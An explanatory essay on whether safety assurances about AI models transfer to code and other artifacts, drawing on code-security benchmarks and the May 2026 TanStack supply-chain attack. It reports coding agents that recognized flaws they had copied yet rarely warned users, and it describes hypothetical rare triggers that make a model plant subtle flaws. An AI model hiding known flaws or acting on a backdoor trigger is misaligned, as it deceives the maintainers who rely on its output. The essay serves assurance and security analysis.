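# Do safety assurances about an AI model carry over to what the model produces?

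## What an assurance about a model says, and what it leaves open

Developers, testers and auditors publish certificates, test scores, declarations about training data and other statements meant to give people confidence in an AI model as a whole. These statements are model-level assurances. But most people who depend on AI rely on an artifact, a specific thing that a model produced, such as a piece of code, a research paper, a proof, a dataset or another model. Whether confidence in the model justifies confidence in the artifact depends on what the assurance covers.

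Suppose a contributor sends a software project a forty-line change to how users log in. The change is labeled "written by Model M, which passed safety evaluation E, was trained only on licensed data, and comes from a company certified to standard S", and all of this is true. The maintainer, who decides whether to accept the change, wants to know whether the code works and whether it introduces a security vulnerability.

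Each statement in the label has a subject, a property and some conditions, though the label leaves out the conditions. For "passed safety evaluation E", the subject is Model M, the property is a good enough score, and the conditions are the tasks, instructions and settings that the testers chose. The subject of the licence statement is a body of data, and the property is that the developer held rights to all of it, on whatever terms the licences set. The certificate is about the company, as an auditor found it on certain dates. Only the opening words, "written by Model M", are about the change, and they give its provenance, meaning where it came from and how it came about. None of the three assurances is about the forty lines themselves, so any reassurance the label gives about those lines depends on that provenance.

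### Certificates, scores and statements about data

A certification is a third party's statement that a company, model or product meets a specific standard. Typically, an auditing firm checks whether a developer assigns responsibility for risks, keeps records and handles incidents as the standard requires, and issues a certificate if it does. The auditor may do all this without running the model.

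An evaluation result is a score or rate measured by running a model on a set of test tasks under stated conditions. Developers publish many of these results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, testers sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and counted how often its response did not help with the harm. The share was 94.67% for the model on its own, without added instructions.

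The same document contains a training-data attestation, which is a statement of what data a model was or was not trained on and what rights the developer had to use it. Anthropic says the training data is a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It also says its web crawler follows site owners' instructions about crawling and does not access password-protected pages. This is a much weaker assurance than "only licensed data", because a page can be open to crawlers and still be under copyright.

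### Three meanings of "safe"

People use the word "safety" for at least three different properties of a model. It can mean that the model refuses harmful requests, that it lacks dangerous abilities (which makes its refusals matter less), or that it does not act against its users, for instance by deceiving them or going beyond what they authorized.

Developers measure these properties separately, and they can move in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model resists jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals) much better than its predecessor and stays more reliably within its authorized scope. It is also the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding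 each step. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the phrase "made safe for general use" refers mainly to safeguards against misuse.

None of the three properties guarantees that the model's code is free of security flaws. A request for a login form is harmless, so a model with perfect refusals will write one, and the form may still pass whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A model's lack of dangerous abilities doesn't help either, and may make its code less secure, because a programmer who cannot recognize an exploitable flaw is less able to avoid one. A model that never acts against its users can still introduce flaws by mistake. Knowing the rules is not enough to prevent this, since Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that models can recognize secure-coding principles and still fail to apply them.

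The "Secure and defensive coding" section of Anthropic's card reports how often the company's filters wrongly block programmers doing defensive work. It does not measure how secure the model's own code is, though a buyer who reads only the heading might think it does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, that with a few exceptions nobody can answer a safety question without specifying a context. For example, the text of a phishing email urges the reader to follow a link before a deadline, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures.

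*AI safety is sometimes a model property* replied to the blanket form of the claim by arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its deployment. That seems right as advice on where to intervene, but it does little for the maintainer, because training M to refuse certain requests can be well worth doing and still doesn't check the login code. The exceptions that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, such as child sexual abuse material and memorized copyrighted text, are more useful for judging artifacts, because there the fault lies in the output itself. A security flaw is a mixed case, since the flaw is in the code but how much it matters depends on where the code runs.

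In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call work on a model apart from any particular application "upstream" safety. They call the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. Evaluation E is upstream work, while the maintainer's problem is downstream.

### Four questions that decide transfer

An assurance transfers when its truth about the model gives good reason to believe a stated claim about the artifact. The claim has to be definite. "This code is fine" is too vague to support or refute, while "no visitor can log in without a valid password" will do. Whether an assurance transfers to such a claim turns on four questions:

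1. Is the assured property one that artifacts can have?
2. Did the assured model make this artifact?
3. Did the model make it under conditions like those of the test?
4. Does the assurance cover every output, or only a rate?

Much of the label cannot apply to a code change. A code change receives no requests, so it cannot refuse harmful ones. It has no management system for an auditor to inspect, and no training data. It may contain copied text, but whether it does is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

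Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, puts this in formal terms, as part of a proposed scheme for deciding when evidence may count toward releasing software or hardware. Every source of evidence gets a profile, outside its own control, of the properties it is able to establish. For a passing piece of evidence *e*, the properties that count are

TrustedProps(*e*) = properties(*e*) ∩ Cap(source(*e*))

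A property counts only if it is claimed in the evidence and the source's profile, Cap, allows it. A claim about the artifact requires a set of properties. The evidence is sufficient only if the properties that count cover that whole set and no evidence for the claim records a failure or an error. A unit test therefore cannot establish that a human approved a release, and a list of components cannot establish that the software meets its requirements.

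The claim about passwords depends on a property of the login code. Evaluation E can show how M responds to harmful requests, the data statement can establish rights in the training data, and the certificate can show how the company manages itself. Even together, they do not establish that the login code has the required property, and a second certificate of the same sort would not change this. Koch offers a design with a reference implementation but does not claim that it has improved results in production, so the design is useful here as a precise way of stating the problem.

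Some evaluations do measure a property that individual outputs can have. For example, testers can measure the share of a model's programs that pass security tests. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) reports such results from a benchmark called CodeBench, but warns that readers could mistake an agent that passes for one that writes secure code in general. The scores compare agents on one synthetic set of tests and, according to the paper, do not replace a security audit of the code before anyone deploys it.

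Even when an assurance covers the relevant property, it has to be about the right model. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split the claim that a system has property P into two assertions. The first is that some configuration had P when testers evaluated it. The second is that the system people later reach under the same name is that configuration. They call a claim bound when a later party can reliably work out from the identifier which configuration it concerns. An unbound claim may be true of some system, but nobody can tell which one.

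A model's name only loosely identifies the system that answers a user. That system is a served model, which combines weights, instructions, filters and settings, and a provider can change any of these without changing the name. One name can also cover two models. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answer queries on some topics, so a person who used Fable 5 might have text that Opus 4.8 wrote. The safeguards behind this switch triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Different names can also refer to the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For an artifact, someone must also establish a link beyond the two that Ristea and Mavroudis describe, by showing that this particular change came from that configuration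 and that nobody edited it afterwards.

The conditions a model runs under can matter as much as which model it is. The 94.67% in Anthropic's card is the share of harmless responses from the model without added instructions. On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, the same weights run with a standing set of instructions, and the share was 99.53%. The failure rate was therefore 0.47% rather than 5.33%. The design in *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) treats any change of model, prompt or serving arrangement as a new evaluated configuration. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, warns that a single jailbreak or monitoring result does not automatically carry over to settings with other tools, kinds of input or incentives.

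Read strictly, this would rule out every transfer, since no real task matches a test exactly. The maintainer needs a reason to think that the differences do not matter for the property at issue. That reason is hard to find if the testers gave M short exercises in small, clean projects and the contributor ran it for hours in a large, old one.

The remaining problem is coverage, because a rate describes many outputs together and not any particular one. If 95 in every 100 of M's changes pass some test, the login change may still be one of the other five. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. Another NIST report, AI 800-3, shows how to estimate a model's "generalized accuracy", its expected accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test,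 along with the uncertainty. That is a better number to have, but it is still a rate. Researchers at Princeton, commenting on the benchmark guidance, added that an agent can behave inconsistently when it repeats the same task under identical conditions. Even if M passed this same task yesterday, today's attempt could have failed.

Some assurances cover every case, but the cases may be inputs rather than outputs. "Trained only on licensed data" describes everything that went into M, but not what comes out. A proof that a tool preserves some property in everything it produces would cover outputs, so a user could rely on an artifact having that property without inspecting it. If an assurance gives only a rate, or concerns the wrong kind of property, the maintainer needs an artifact-level check, meaning a test, review or proof applied to the forty lines themselves, regardless of who or what wrote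 them.

### Hashes, signatures and the person who signs off

Labels of this sort often come with two cryptographic tools. A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, as TechTarget's *digital signature* explains. A matching hash therefore shows that a file is the same one somebody described earlier, but it doesn't show anything about the file's quality.

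A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from data with a private key, and that others can check with the matching public key. According to NIST's glossary entry *digital signature*, it lets people verify where the data came from and that nobody has altered it, and it keeps the signer from later denying the signature. The source it identifies is whoever holds the private key.

If M's developer signed the label together with a hash of the change, the label would become an attestation, a statement by a named party about a named subject. The maintainer would know that the developer, or someone with its key, had vouched for those words in connection with those forty lines. But the words would still describe M, its data and its maker, not the change. Koch applies the same limit to signed provenance for software, which can establish how someone built a file but does not by itself prove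 that the file meets its requirements.

The Linux kernel project, by contrast, has removed the model's name from its tag for AI-assisted changes. Its rules used to ask contributors to name the AI tool and model version they had used. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed the tag "Assisted-by: LLM" instead, arguing that naming the model gave companies free advertising while adding "little or no useful information". The project adopted the wording. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* rules also bar AI agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A human must add that line, review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution.

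## Security benchmarks and a single piece of generated code

A code-security score is closer to what the maintainer wants to know than any other assurance that comes with an AI model, because testers base it on the security of code the model wrote. But the score describes a batch of test answers, which don't include the login change written for the maintainer's project.

### How a code-security test works

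A typical test gives the model a task, checks that the resulting code works, and attacks or scans the code to look for security flaws. The task describes what the software should do and usually doesn't mention security, since most users don't mention it either.

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built 450 such tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities and gave them to coding agents, which are models with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. In one task, the agent had to rewrite the part of a Java program that imports user-uploaded archives. The specification required each entry to be parsed as YAML, a text format for structured data. An agent running the model Kimi-K3 wrote a 207-line file, compiled the project and tested its own work. The code passed all 14 of the benchmark's hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. Kimi-K3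 had used a YAML loader in its default mode, which lets an uploaded file decide what kinds of objects the program creates, and an attacker can exploit that. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the loader's safe mode and passed all the tests.

An empty answer would pass every security test in this benchmark because it contains nothing to exploit, so Wu and colleagues count a task as a success only if the code passes both the functional and the security tests. The team's experts found that many security tests in an existing collection inspected the text of the code rather than its behavior, so a program could sometimes pass by containing the right comments. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program. As a control, they pasted lines of the real fix into the vulnerable code as comments and confirmed that it still failed the rewritten tests.

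A successful attack proves that code has a flaw, but code that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. A scanner instead searches the code, without running it, for patterns known to be dangerous. This is practical to do on every change, but scanners miss flaws that match none of their patterns and sometimes flag sound code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites two measurements of how much scanners miss. On code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, one scanner found the weakness in question in 18.46% of samples, while people who read the same samples found it in 73.84%. Another scanner caught 79% of the flaws that people had labeled.

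### Recent scores

Veracode, which sells code scanning and other security testing, has tested more than 100 models. In July, Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that the average security pass rate had stalled at 56%. In October, Veracode (2026) announced the "first meaningful gain" since 2025, with an average of 62%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared the top score of 73%, up from a previous best of 68%.

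The October round covered 18 models, four programming languages and four kinds of flaw, and the prompts contained no security instructions. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, went through the pass rates for each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The program uses an unsafe method to protect data | 87% | 87.4% |
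| SQL injection | A user's input becomes part of a database command | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | A user's input becomes part of a web page and can run there as a script | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | A user's input forges entries in the program's log | 12% | 12.6% |

None of the four rates is close to the 62% average, so a team that relied on it would be too pessimistic about database commands and much too optimistic about web pages. According to Vonk, the rates differ because a model can often avoid cross-site scripting by choosing a safe function it has seen many times, but to avoid log injection it has to follow a piece of input through the whole program.

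The six-point rise is also uncertain. Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from the addition of stronger models. And as Vonk noticed, the October rates for the four kinds of flaw average 50.4%, not the headline 62%. The July rates average about 49%, against a headline of 56%. Some kinds of flaw may have had more tasks or been given more weight, but Vonk found no explanation in Veracode's post or press release. The number of tasks may also be small. The July round had 80, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). If October had as many, each model faced an average of 20 tasks per kind of flaw, and with 20 tasks, a single result changes a model's rate by five points.

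Veracode also has a commercial interest in the result. Vonk points out that the company's October post recommends a mid-priced model plus Veracode's scanner over a top model without checks. However, Santos de Moura and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum found much the same pattern by attacking running programs instead of scanning them. In their tests, too, log injection affected nearly all the working code in the tasks that tested for it, in every model family.

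The Bochum team tested 32 models from seven developers, covering three successive generations from each. Every model wrote 100 versions of each of 119 short functions, for a total of 380,800 programs. The researchers ran each program through a functional test and an attack, and defined the gap between working and secure code as

gap = share of programs that work − share that work and are secure

Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 13 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 94% of Gemini's programs worked, the attack succeeded against about 30% of its working programs.

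In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that both worked and was secure than the first one did. But no family closed the gap between the share of programs that worked and the share that both worked and were secure, because models also got better at writing code that works. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of working programs rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose by about as much, so the gap barely changed.

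The team also calculated how often at least one of 50 attempts would succeed, which can be much higher than the success rate of a single attempt. Suppose a model writes secure, working code for a task in 5 of 100 attempts. One attempt picked at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being good, while a random 50 have a 97% chance of including at least one good one. The second number matters to someone who can reliably pick out the good attempt, but the maintainer has only one attempt to look at.

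Some weaknesses came back after earlier models had nearly eliminated them. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost stopped writing code that runs a user's input as a program, but Gemini 3.1 Pro started again. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model, was less secure than its predecessor GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 weaknesses that the researchers examined most closely. In one case, a more sophisticated solution caused the weakness. When asked for a search function, earlier models wrote a plain text search, while the newest flagship models from three developers treated the search term as a regular expression, a pattern for matching text. This lets an attacker supply a pattern and a text that take an enormous amount of computation to match.

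The programming language also mattered. When the task was to verify a signed token, 73% of the working Go programs were insecure, compared with 4% of the Python ones. The Python programs did better because the Python library will not decode a token unless the programmer names an algorithm. The researchers acknowledge that several of these comparisons rest on only one or two tasks, so they are better evidence about those tasks than about a whole class of weakness.

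Wu and colleagues got much lower scores. Their six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but even the best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Alibaba helped build the benchmark, and its Qwen model, one of the six, ranked in the middle. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which appears in both studies, the gap between working code and code that was also secure was 13 points in the Bochum study and about 64 points in this one.

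The difference comes mostly from the tests. The Bochum functions are about ten lines long, while Wu and colleagues withheld an average of 155 lines in their smallest tasks and 4,120 in their largest. They also built every task around a place where a real project had been vulnerable, and favored cases with complicated fixes. Neither score measures how often flaws occur in ordinary work, and a maintainer would have to decide which test the login change resembles more.

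Results for the same vulnerability changed with the size of the task. Wu and colleagues turned each of their 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks, which asked the agent to fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a larger part of the project. The best agent wrote secure, working code in all three for only about 12% of the vulnerabilities. Results also varied by vulnerability type. Across all six agents, the rate of secure, working code was 34.3% for memory errors, 18.3% for access control (who may do what) and 0.7% for the exposure of private information. Careful coding includes bounds checks, but the specification never stated who may see which data.

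### The same task in a different project

A test measures how a model performs in the setting the testers chose. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested how much the setting matters by keeping the task the same and changing only the security of the code already in the project.

The researchers ran two experiments. In each of the first experiment's 96 tasks, an agent wrote a new backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. The project folder was either empty or held up to five finished backends that appeared to be other programmers' work but were prepared by the researchers with AI help. The new backend did not depend on the existing ones, and the instructions did not mention them. Each existing backend had a secure version and an insecure one, both of which worked. The researchers then ran functional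 tests and attacks on the agent's code.

The second experiment used real projects written in C and C++, languages in which a missing check can let a program read or write memory it should not. The researchers searched 1,507 known vulnerabilities for ones fixed by changing a single function, in projects that also contained similar code elsewhere. They reviewed about 50 candidates by hand and kept 20, from five projects. For each vulnerability, they removed the vulnerable passage and asked the agent to write it again from a short description that did not mention the flaw.

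Each of these 20 tasks came in two versions, one with the relevant safety check in the similar code elsewhere in the project and one without it. To make sure that this difference did not affect the result directly, the researchers put the original vulnerable passage and then the official fix into both versions. In both, the known attack worked against the vulnerable passage and failed against the fix. Any difference in the agents' results between the versions therefore had to come from the code they wrote.

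Across five models, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure projects than in the secure ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91.0% to 42.0%, a proportional drop of more than half. The paper's abstract gives the average difference as "35.4%", but the figure is in percentage points.

For the backends, insecure neighboring code lowered the score by an average of 3.4 points across three models, compared with no neighboring code. The C and C++ projects had no such baseline because the agent needs the surrounding code to do the task. Secure neighboring code raised the backend score by 4.4 points, so the difference between secure and insecure surroundings was 7.8 points for backends, against 35.4 for C and C++. Sun and colleagues suggest that existing code has more influence when the agent has to rely on it. A login change to an existing project is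 closer to that situation than a new backend is.

Instructions changed the size of the effect but did not remove it. When the researchers told agents to follow the project's existing style, a common request, the difference in the C and C++ projects grew to between 39 and 55 points. A warning against copying bugs, or a general reminder about security, reduced it to between 11 and 32 points. In the backend experiment, the warning also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code, so the agents seem to have relied less on existing code in general rather than distinguishing good examples from bad.

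The agents mostly reproduced the particular flaws they could copy from the neighboring backends, rather than simply becoming careless around bad code. When those backends had flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new one, the effect was small and inconsistent.

The agents could often recognize these flaws afterwards. When the researchers asked each of three agents whether the flawed C and C++ code it had just written contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Asked separately why they had written the code that way, they said in 76.5% of cases that they were following similar code elsewhere in the project. But they rarely warned the user unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 raised a concern in 11.8% of its flawed results and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three models never did.

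The C and C++ experiment covers only 20 tasks, chosen because the project contained similar code to copy, so the average effect in ordinary projects may be smaller. A result counted as secure if the project compiled and one known attack failed, so some "secure" results may have had other flaws. Some may also not have worked, because the researchers did not run functional tests. Still, the comparison between the two versions is strong evidence, because the task, model and attack were the same.

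A model's published security score therefore can't reflect the state of the project that the login change goes into. That state matters because if the old login code skips a check, the new code is more likely to skip it too.

### From a rate to one file

Even if the testers' conditions match the maintainer's perfectly, the score is still a rate, and an excellent rate leaves more room for flaws than it seems to.

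Suppose a model writes 300 programs and none has a flaw. If the true rate of flaws were *p*, the chance of seeing 300 clean programs would be (1 − *p*)^300. At *p* = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the testers cannot rule out a rate just under 1%. If the model then writes 10,000 programs, about 100 could be flawed. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the testers would need about 30,000 clean programs, and they would have to be sure that their checks had missed no flaws.

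A single file can also contain many decisions that affect security, such as how to store a password or what to do after a failed login. Suppose there are 20 and the model gets each one right 99% of the time. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of at least one flaw. Real decisions are probably not independent. A model that copies an unsafe pattern may repeat it throughout the file, so fewer files would be flawed, but each flawed file would contain more flaws.

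The obvious response is to scan the code. How much a clean scan is worth depends on how likely a flaw was beforehand. If *r* is the starting rate of flaws, *s* the share of flaws that the scanner catches and *f* the share of sound programs that it wrongly flags, then

P(flaw | clean scan) = *r*(1 − *s*) / [*r*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *f*)]

Veracode's 62% average implies a flaw rate of 38%, or 380 flawed programs out of 1,000. A scanner that catches 79% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound programs would miss 80 of the flawed programs and pass 558 of the 620 sound ones. Of the 638 programs that passed the scan, 80, or 12.5%, would have a flaw.

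For cross-site scripting, the failure rate is 82%, so 820 of 1,000 programs would be flawed. The same scanner would miss about 172 of these and pass 162 of the 180 sound programs, so about 52% of the programs with a clean scan would be flawed.

These inputs are illustrative. The two starting rates are from Veracode's October round, the 79% is from an unrelated scanner on other code, and the 10% is an assumption. A real scanner would also catch some kinds of flaw more often than others. But even with different numbers, a clean scan would give less assurance where flaws are common.

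The same formula applies to an agent that reviews its own work. The 69.9% in the Zurich experiment corresponds to *s*, but *f* is unknown for self-review. Sun and colleagues questioned only agents whose code was flawed, so they did not measure how often an agent would report a bug that wasn't there.

### Behavior that depends on a rare trigger

The calculation with 300 clean programs assumes that the test tasks are a fair sample of the work the model will do. This assumption fails for a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances.

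A model might write sound code except when a request mentions a particular company, in which case it adds a subtle flaw. Someone could have trained this into the model deliberately, or it could be an accident of the training data. A model's output depends on everything in its input, so a rare phrase can change the output completely. On all other requests, the model may behave exactly like a sound one, so we couldn't use a score based on those requests to distinguish the two, however many requests we tested.

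Random testing is unlikely to find the trigger. If one request in 100,000 contains it, a test with 1,000 randomly chosen requests has about a 1% chance of including it. Someone who plants a trigger on purpose can make it even harder to find by choosing one that no public test contains. The average rate of flaws would then be tiny, even though the rate for the targeted company could be 100%.

In the Zurich experiment, the same problem arose without anyone intending it. With a general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol had no failures in the secure C and C++ projects, in five attempts at each of 20 tasks. Treated as 100 independent tests, these results would put the failure rate below about 3%. In the insecure projects, with the same tasks and reminder, it failed 32% of the time. Nobody had trained the model to respond to a secret phrase, but the insecure code already in the project worked much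 like a trigger, and a tester who used only secure projects would have missed these failures.

Testers can look for triggers by varying the surroundings, as Sun and colleagues did, but they can only vary what they think of. An artifact-level check doesn't depend on guessing the trigger. If a trigger has led to a flaw in the login code, the flaw is in the forty lines, where a reviewer can find it. But it may be hard to spot, especially if someone designed it to be.

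### What a good score is still good for

No test proves that the next item is sound, yet people reasonably choose suppliers by their track record. Similarly, a good benchmark score is evidence about a model's code, provided the model in use is the one the testers examined. The score can help people choose a model and decide how much to check its code.

The choice of model can matter a lot. In Veracode's October round, the lowest scores were between 44% and 50%, while the best models scored 73%. With the illustrative scanner above, code that passes a scan still has about an 8% chance of containing a flaw if it came from a model that scores 73%, and about a 23% chance if the model scores 44%. A maintainer who cannot inspect every line has good reason to prefer the higher-scoring model. But the score has to be recent and specific, because weaknesses can return. Santos de Moura and colleagues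 advise developers to repeat their security checks whenever they switch to a new version.

Scores for separate weaknesses are more useful than averages because they show which weaknesses to check for. In the Bochum study, choosing a better model did little to prevent log injection or a similar flaw in web headers, so the researchers recommend that a person review any code that writes logs or headers, whichever model produced it. People who use AI assistants tend to be overconfident about the security of their code, so a list of places to check may help them more than a high average score.

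Test results can also show which practices help. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to each task, asking for the implementation to be secure as well. For three of the four models tested this way, the share of code that was both working and secure rose by 15 to 22 points, including a rise from 24.7% to 46.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained only about one point. Using a second model may help too, since different agents succeeded on different tasks. At least one of the six agents wrote secure, working code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best agent alone. But someone would still need a way to tell which answers were secure, and for the other 56% of tasks, no agent wrote code that was both secure and working.

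The scores suggest checking access control first in the login change, because models do much worse on it. The maintainer should test directly whether a visitor can get in with a wrong password, an empty one or an expired session. Models usually avoid SQL injection, so a scan may be enough for the database commands. Since agents copy the code they find, the maintainer should also review the old login code.

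## Signed software that carried malware: the TanStack attack of May 2026

Suppose the maintainer checks the login change, finds it sound and adds it to the project. Most users will never read those forty lines. They install a package, a file someone made from the source code, and rely on it containing the code the maintainer reviewed.

JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from npm, a public registry that belongs to GitHub. A package's page could link to a source repository, but the link did not prove that the package was built from the code there. In 2023, npm introduced signed provenance records to close this gap. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) described the aim as letting people trace a package directly to the exact version of its source code.

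On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious package versions with provenance records of this kind. The signatures were genuine, and the records correctly identified where the packages came from.

### What a provenance record contains

A build is the process that turns source code into a package, for example by translating and combining files. Many projects run builds on a hosted build platform such as GitHub Actions, which follows a workflow, a set of instructions stored with the source code.

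Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, printed much of the record for one of the malicious packages. Its main parts, together with the file hash and signature that npm requires, were:

| Part | Content | What a user can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| File | The package's name, version and hash | Whether this is the file that the record describes |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub | Whether the build ran on a platform the user trusts |
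| Source | The main branch of TanStack's repository | Whether the code came from the official project |
| Workflow | The project's usual release workflow | Whether the project's normal process made the release |
| Signature | A certificate issued to that workflow | Whether the record is authentic and unaltered |

The format comes from in-toto, a framework for making statements about software. An in-toto statement identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim to it. The claim can be about anything, such as a build or a code review. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification that sets out what a claim about a build should contain and how well the build platform must protect it.

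GitHub's *Details on npm provenance* explains how Sigstore, a free public service, handles the signing. The build platform gives the running workflow a short-lived identity token that names the workflow and its repository. The publishing tool creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public one to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that links the key to the workflow. The tool signs the record, enters it in a public log and deletes the keys. Developers therefore have no long-term signing key to protect, but anyone who steals the token can sign as the workflow until the token expires.

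Before npm accepts the package, it checks the signature, compares the file's hash with the one in the record, and confirms that the certificate names the repository listed in the package. The publishing tool writes the record inside the build, where other code could falsify it, so npm also compares the record with the certificate, which the build cannot change.

Users then need a policy for deciding which records to accept. SLSA recommends that they keep a list of trusted builders, along with the repository and build settings they expect for each package, and reject anything that doesn't match. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* warns that generating these records has no security benefit unless somebody verifies them.

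In practice, verification policies can check little. According to the software blog Engineer in Tokyo, GitHub's verification tool compares the expected owner or repository with the certificate and does not need the rest of the record. npm's *Viewing package provenance* explains that a package with provenance gets a green check mark on npm's website, which leads to links to its source, workflow and log entry. The Open Source Security Foundation's guide *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023) had advised registries to show that a package has provenance without suggesting that it is automatically trustworthy, a distinction that a green check mark doesn't make very clear.

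### The three build levels

SLSA ranks builds by how hard it is to tamper with them or forge their records. Level 1 only requires a record to exist. The record may be unsigned and is trivial to forge, but it can reveal mistakes, such as a release built from code that isn't in the official repository.

At Level 2, a hosted platform generates and signs the record. This protects the package after the build, because an altered file won't match the signed hash. It also exposes impostors, who can't produce a record from a repository they don't control. However, Level 2 doesn't specify how well the platform must resist attacks by its own users, and according to SLSA, a deliberate attack on the record may be easy.

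Level 3 adds protection during the build. The platform must prevent builds from influencing one another, even within the same project, and must prevent the steps that the project defines from accessing the platform's signing secrets. To forge a record, an attacker would have to exploit a vulnerability beyond the abilities of most adversaries.

### Six minutes in May

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. According to Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026), programmers download one of them, react-router, more than 12.7 million times a week.

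On the morning of May 11, the attacker proposed a change to TanStack's repository. Anyone can propose a change, and the attack did not require TanStack's developers to accept it. One of the project's automatic checks was misconfigured and ran the proposed code with privileges meant for the project's own code. The attacker's code then placed altered files in a cache, a store of files that later builds reuse to save time.

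The files stayed in the cache for nearly eight hours, until a legitimate update that evening started the release workflow, which loaded them. The attacker's code then ran inside TanStack's real release process and took the identity token. The workflow skipped its publishing step because its tests failed, but the attacker's code used the token to publish packages directly.

Two malicious versions of each of the 42 affected packages were published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to GitHub's security advisory (2026). The malware stole passwords and keys from computers where people installed it, then used them to infect other packages those people maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral and the automation company UiPath. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was also affected downstream. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack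 npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the incident did not go beyond the company's GitHub environment or reach customers' production systems.

Every entry in the table above was true of the malicious packages. A GitHub machine had run TanStack's release workflow from the main branch, and the attacker had not modified that workflow. Sigstore had issued a real certificate for a real token. The hash in the record matched the malicious file because the attacker's code had created the record for that file.

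A user might still have wrongly concluded that the package was what TanStack's source code normally produces. The record did not establish this, because the platform had recorded only which build ran, and code inside the build had supplied the file. SLSA allows the build's own steps to report the hash of their output, even at Level 3. The Go documentation for the record format, *package v1*, describes the builder as an entity "trusted to have correctly performed the operation". The record therefore relies on the assumption that the build was correct, which a valid signature does not test.

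Anyone who opened the packages could see that something was wrong. Kurmi compared an infected version of one package with an earlier clean one. The number of files had grown from 101 to 124, and the download from 190 KB to 905 KB. Most of the added material was in one huge file missing from the package's own list of contents. Snyk reports that automated analysis flagged all 84 malicious versions within six minutes of publication. Snyk sells security tools, so it has an interest in promoting this kind of analysis, but in this case inspecting the packages themselves did catch malware that a check of their origin had missed.

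### The argument over "Level 3"

Kurmi, of the security company StepSecurity, reported on the day of the attack that the packages carried "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance attestations". Snyk and others also called the attestations Level 3. By these accounts, malware had passed the strictest level of the build standard.

SLSA's maintainers replied that the signatures were valid but the level was too low. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, which does not require builds to be isolated from one another. Level 3 forbids a build from planting files in a cache that another build uses or accessing the platform's signing secrets. The attack depended on both, so a platform that met Level 3 would have blocked this route.

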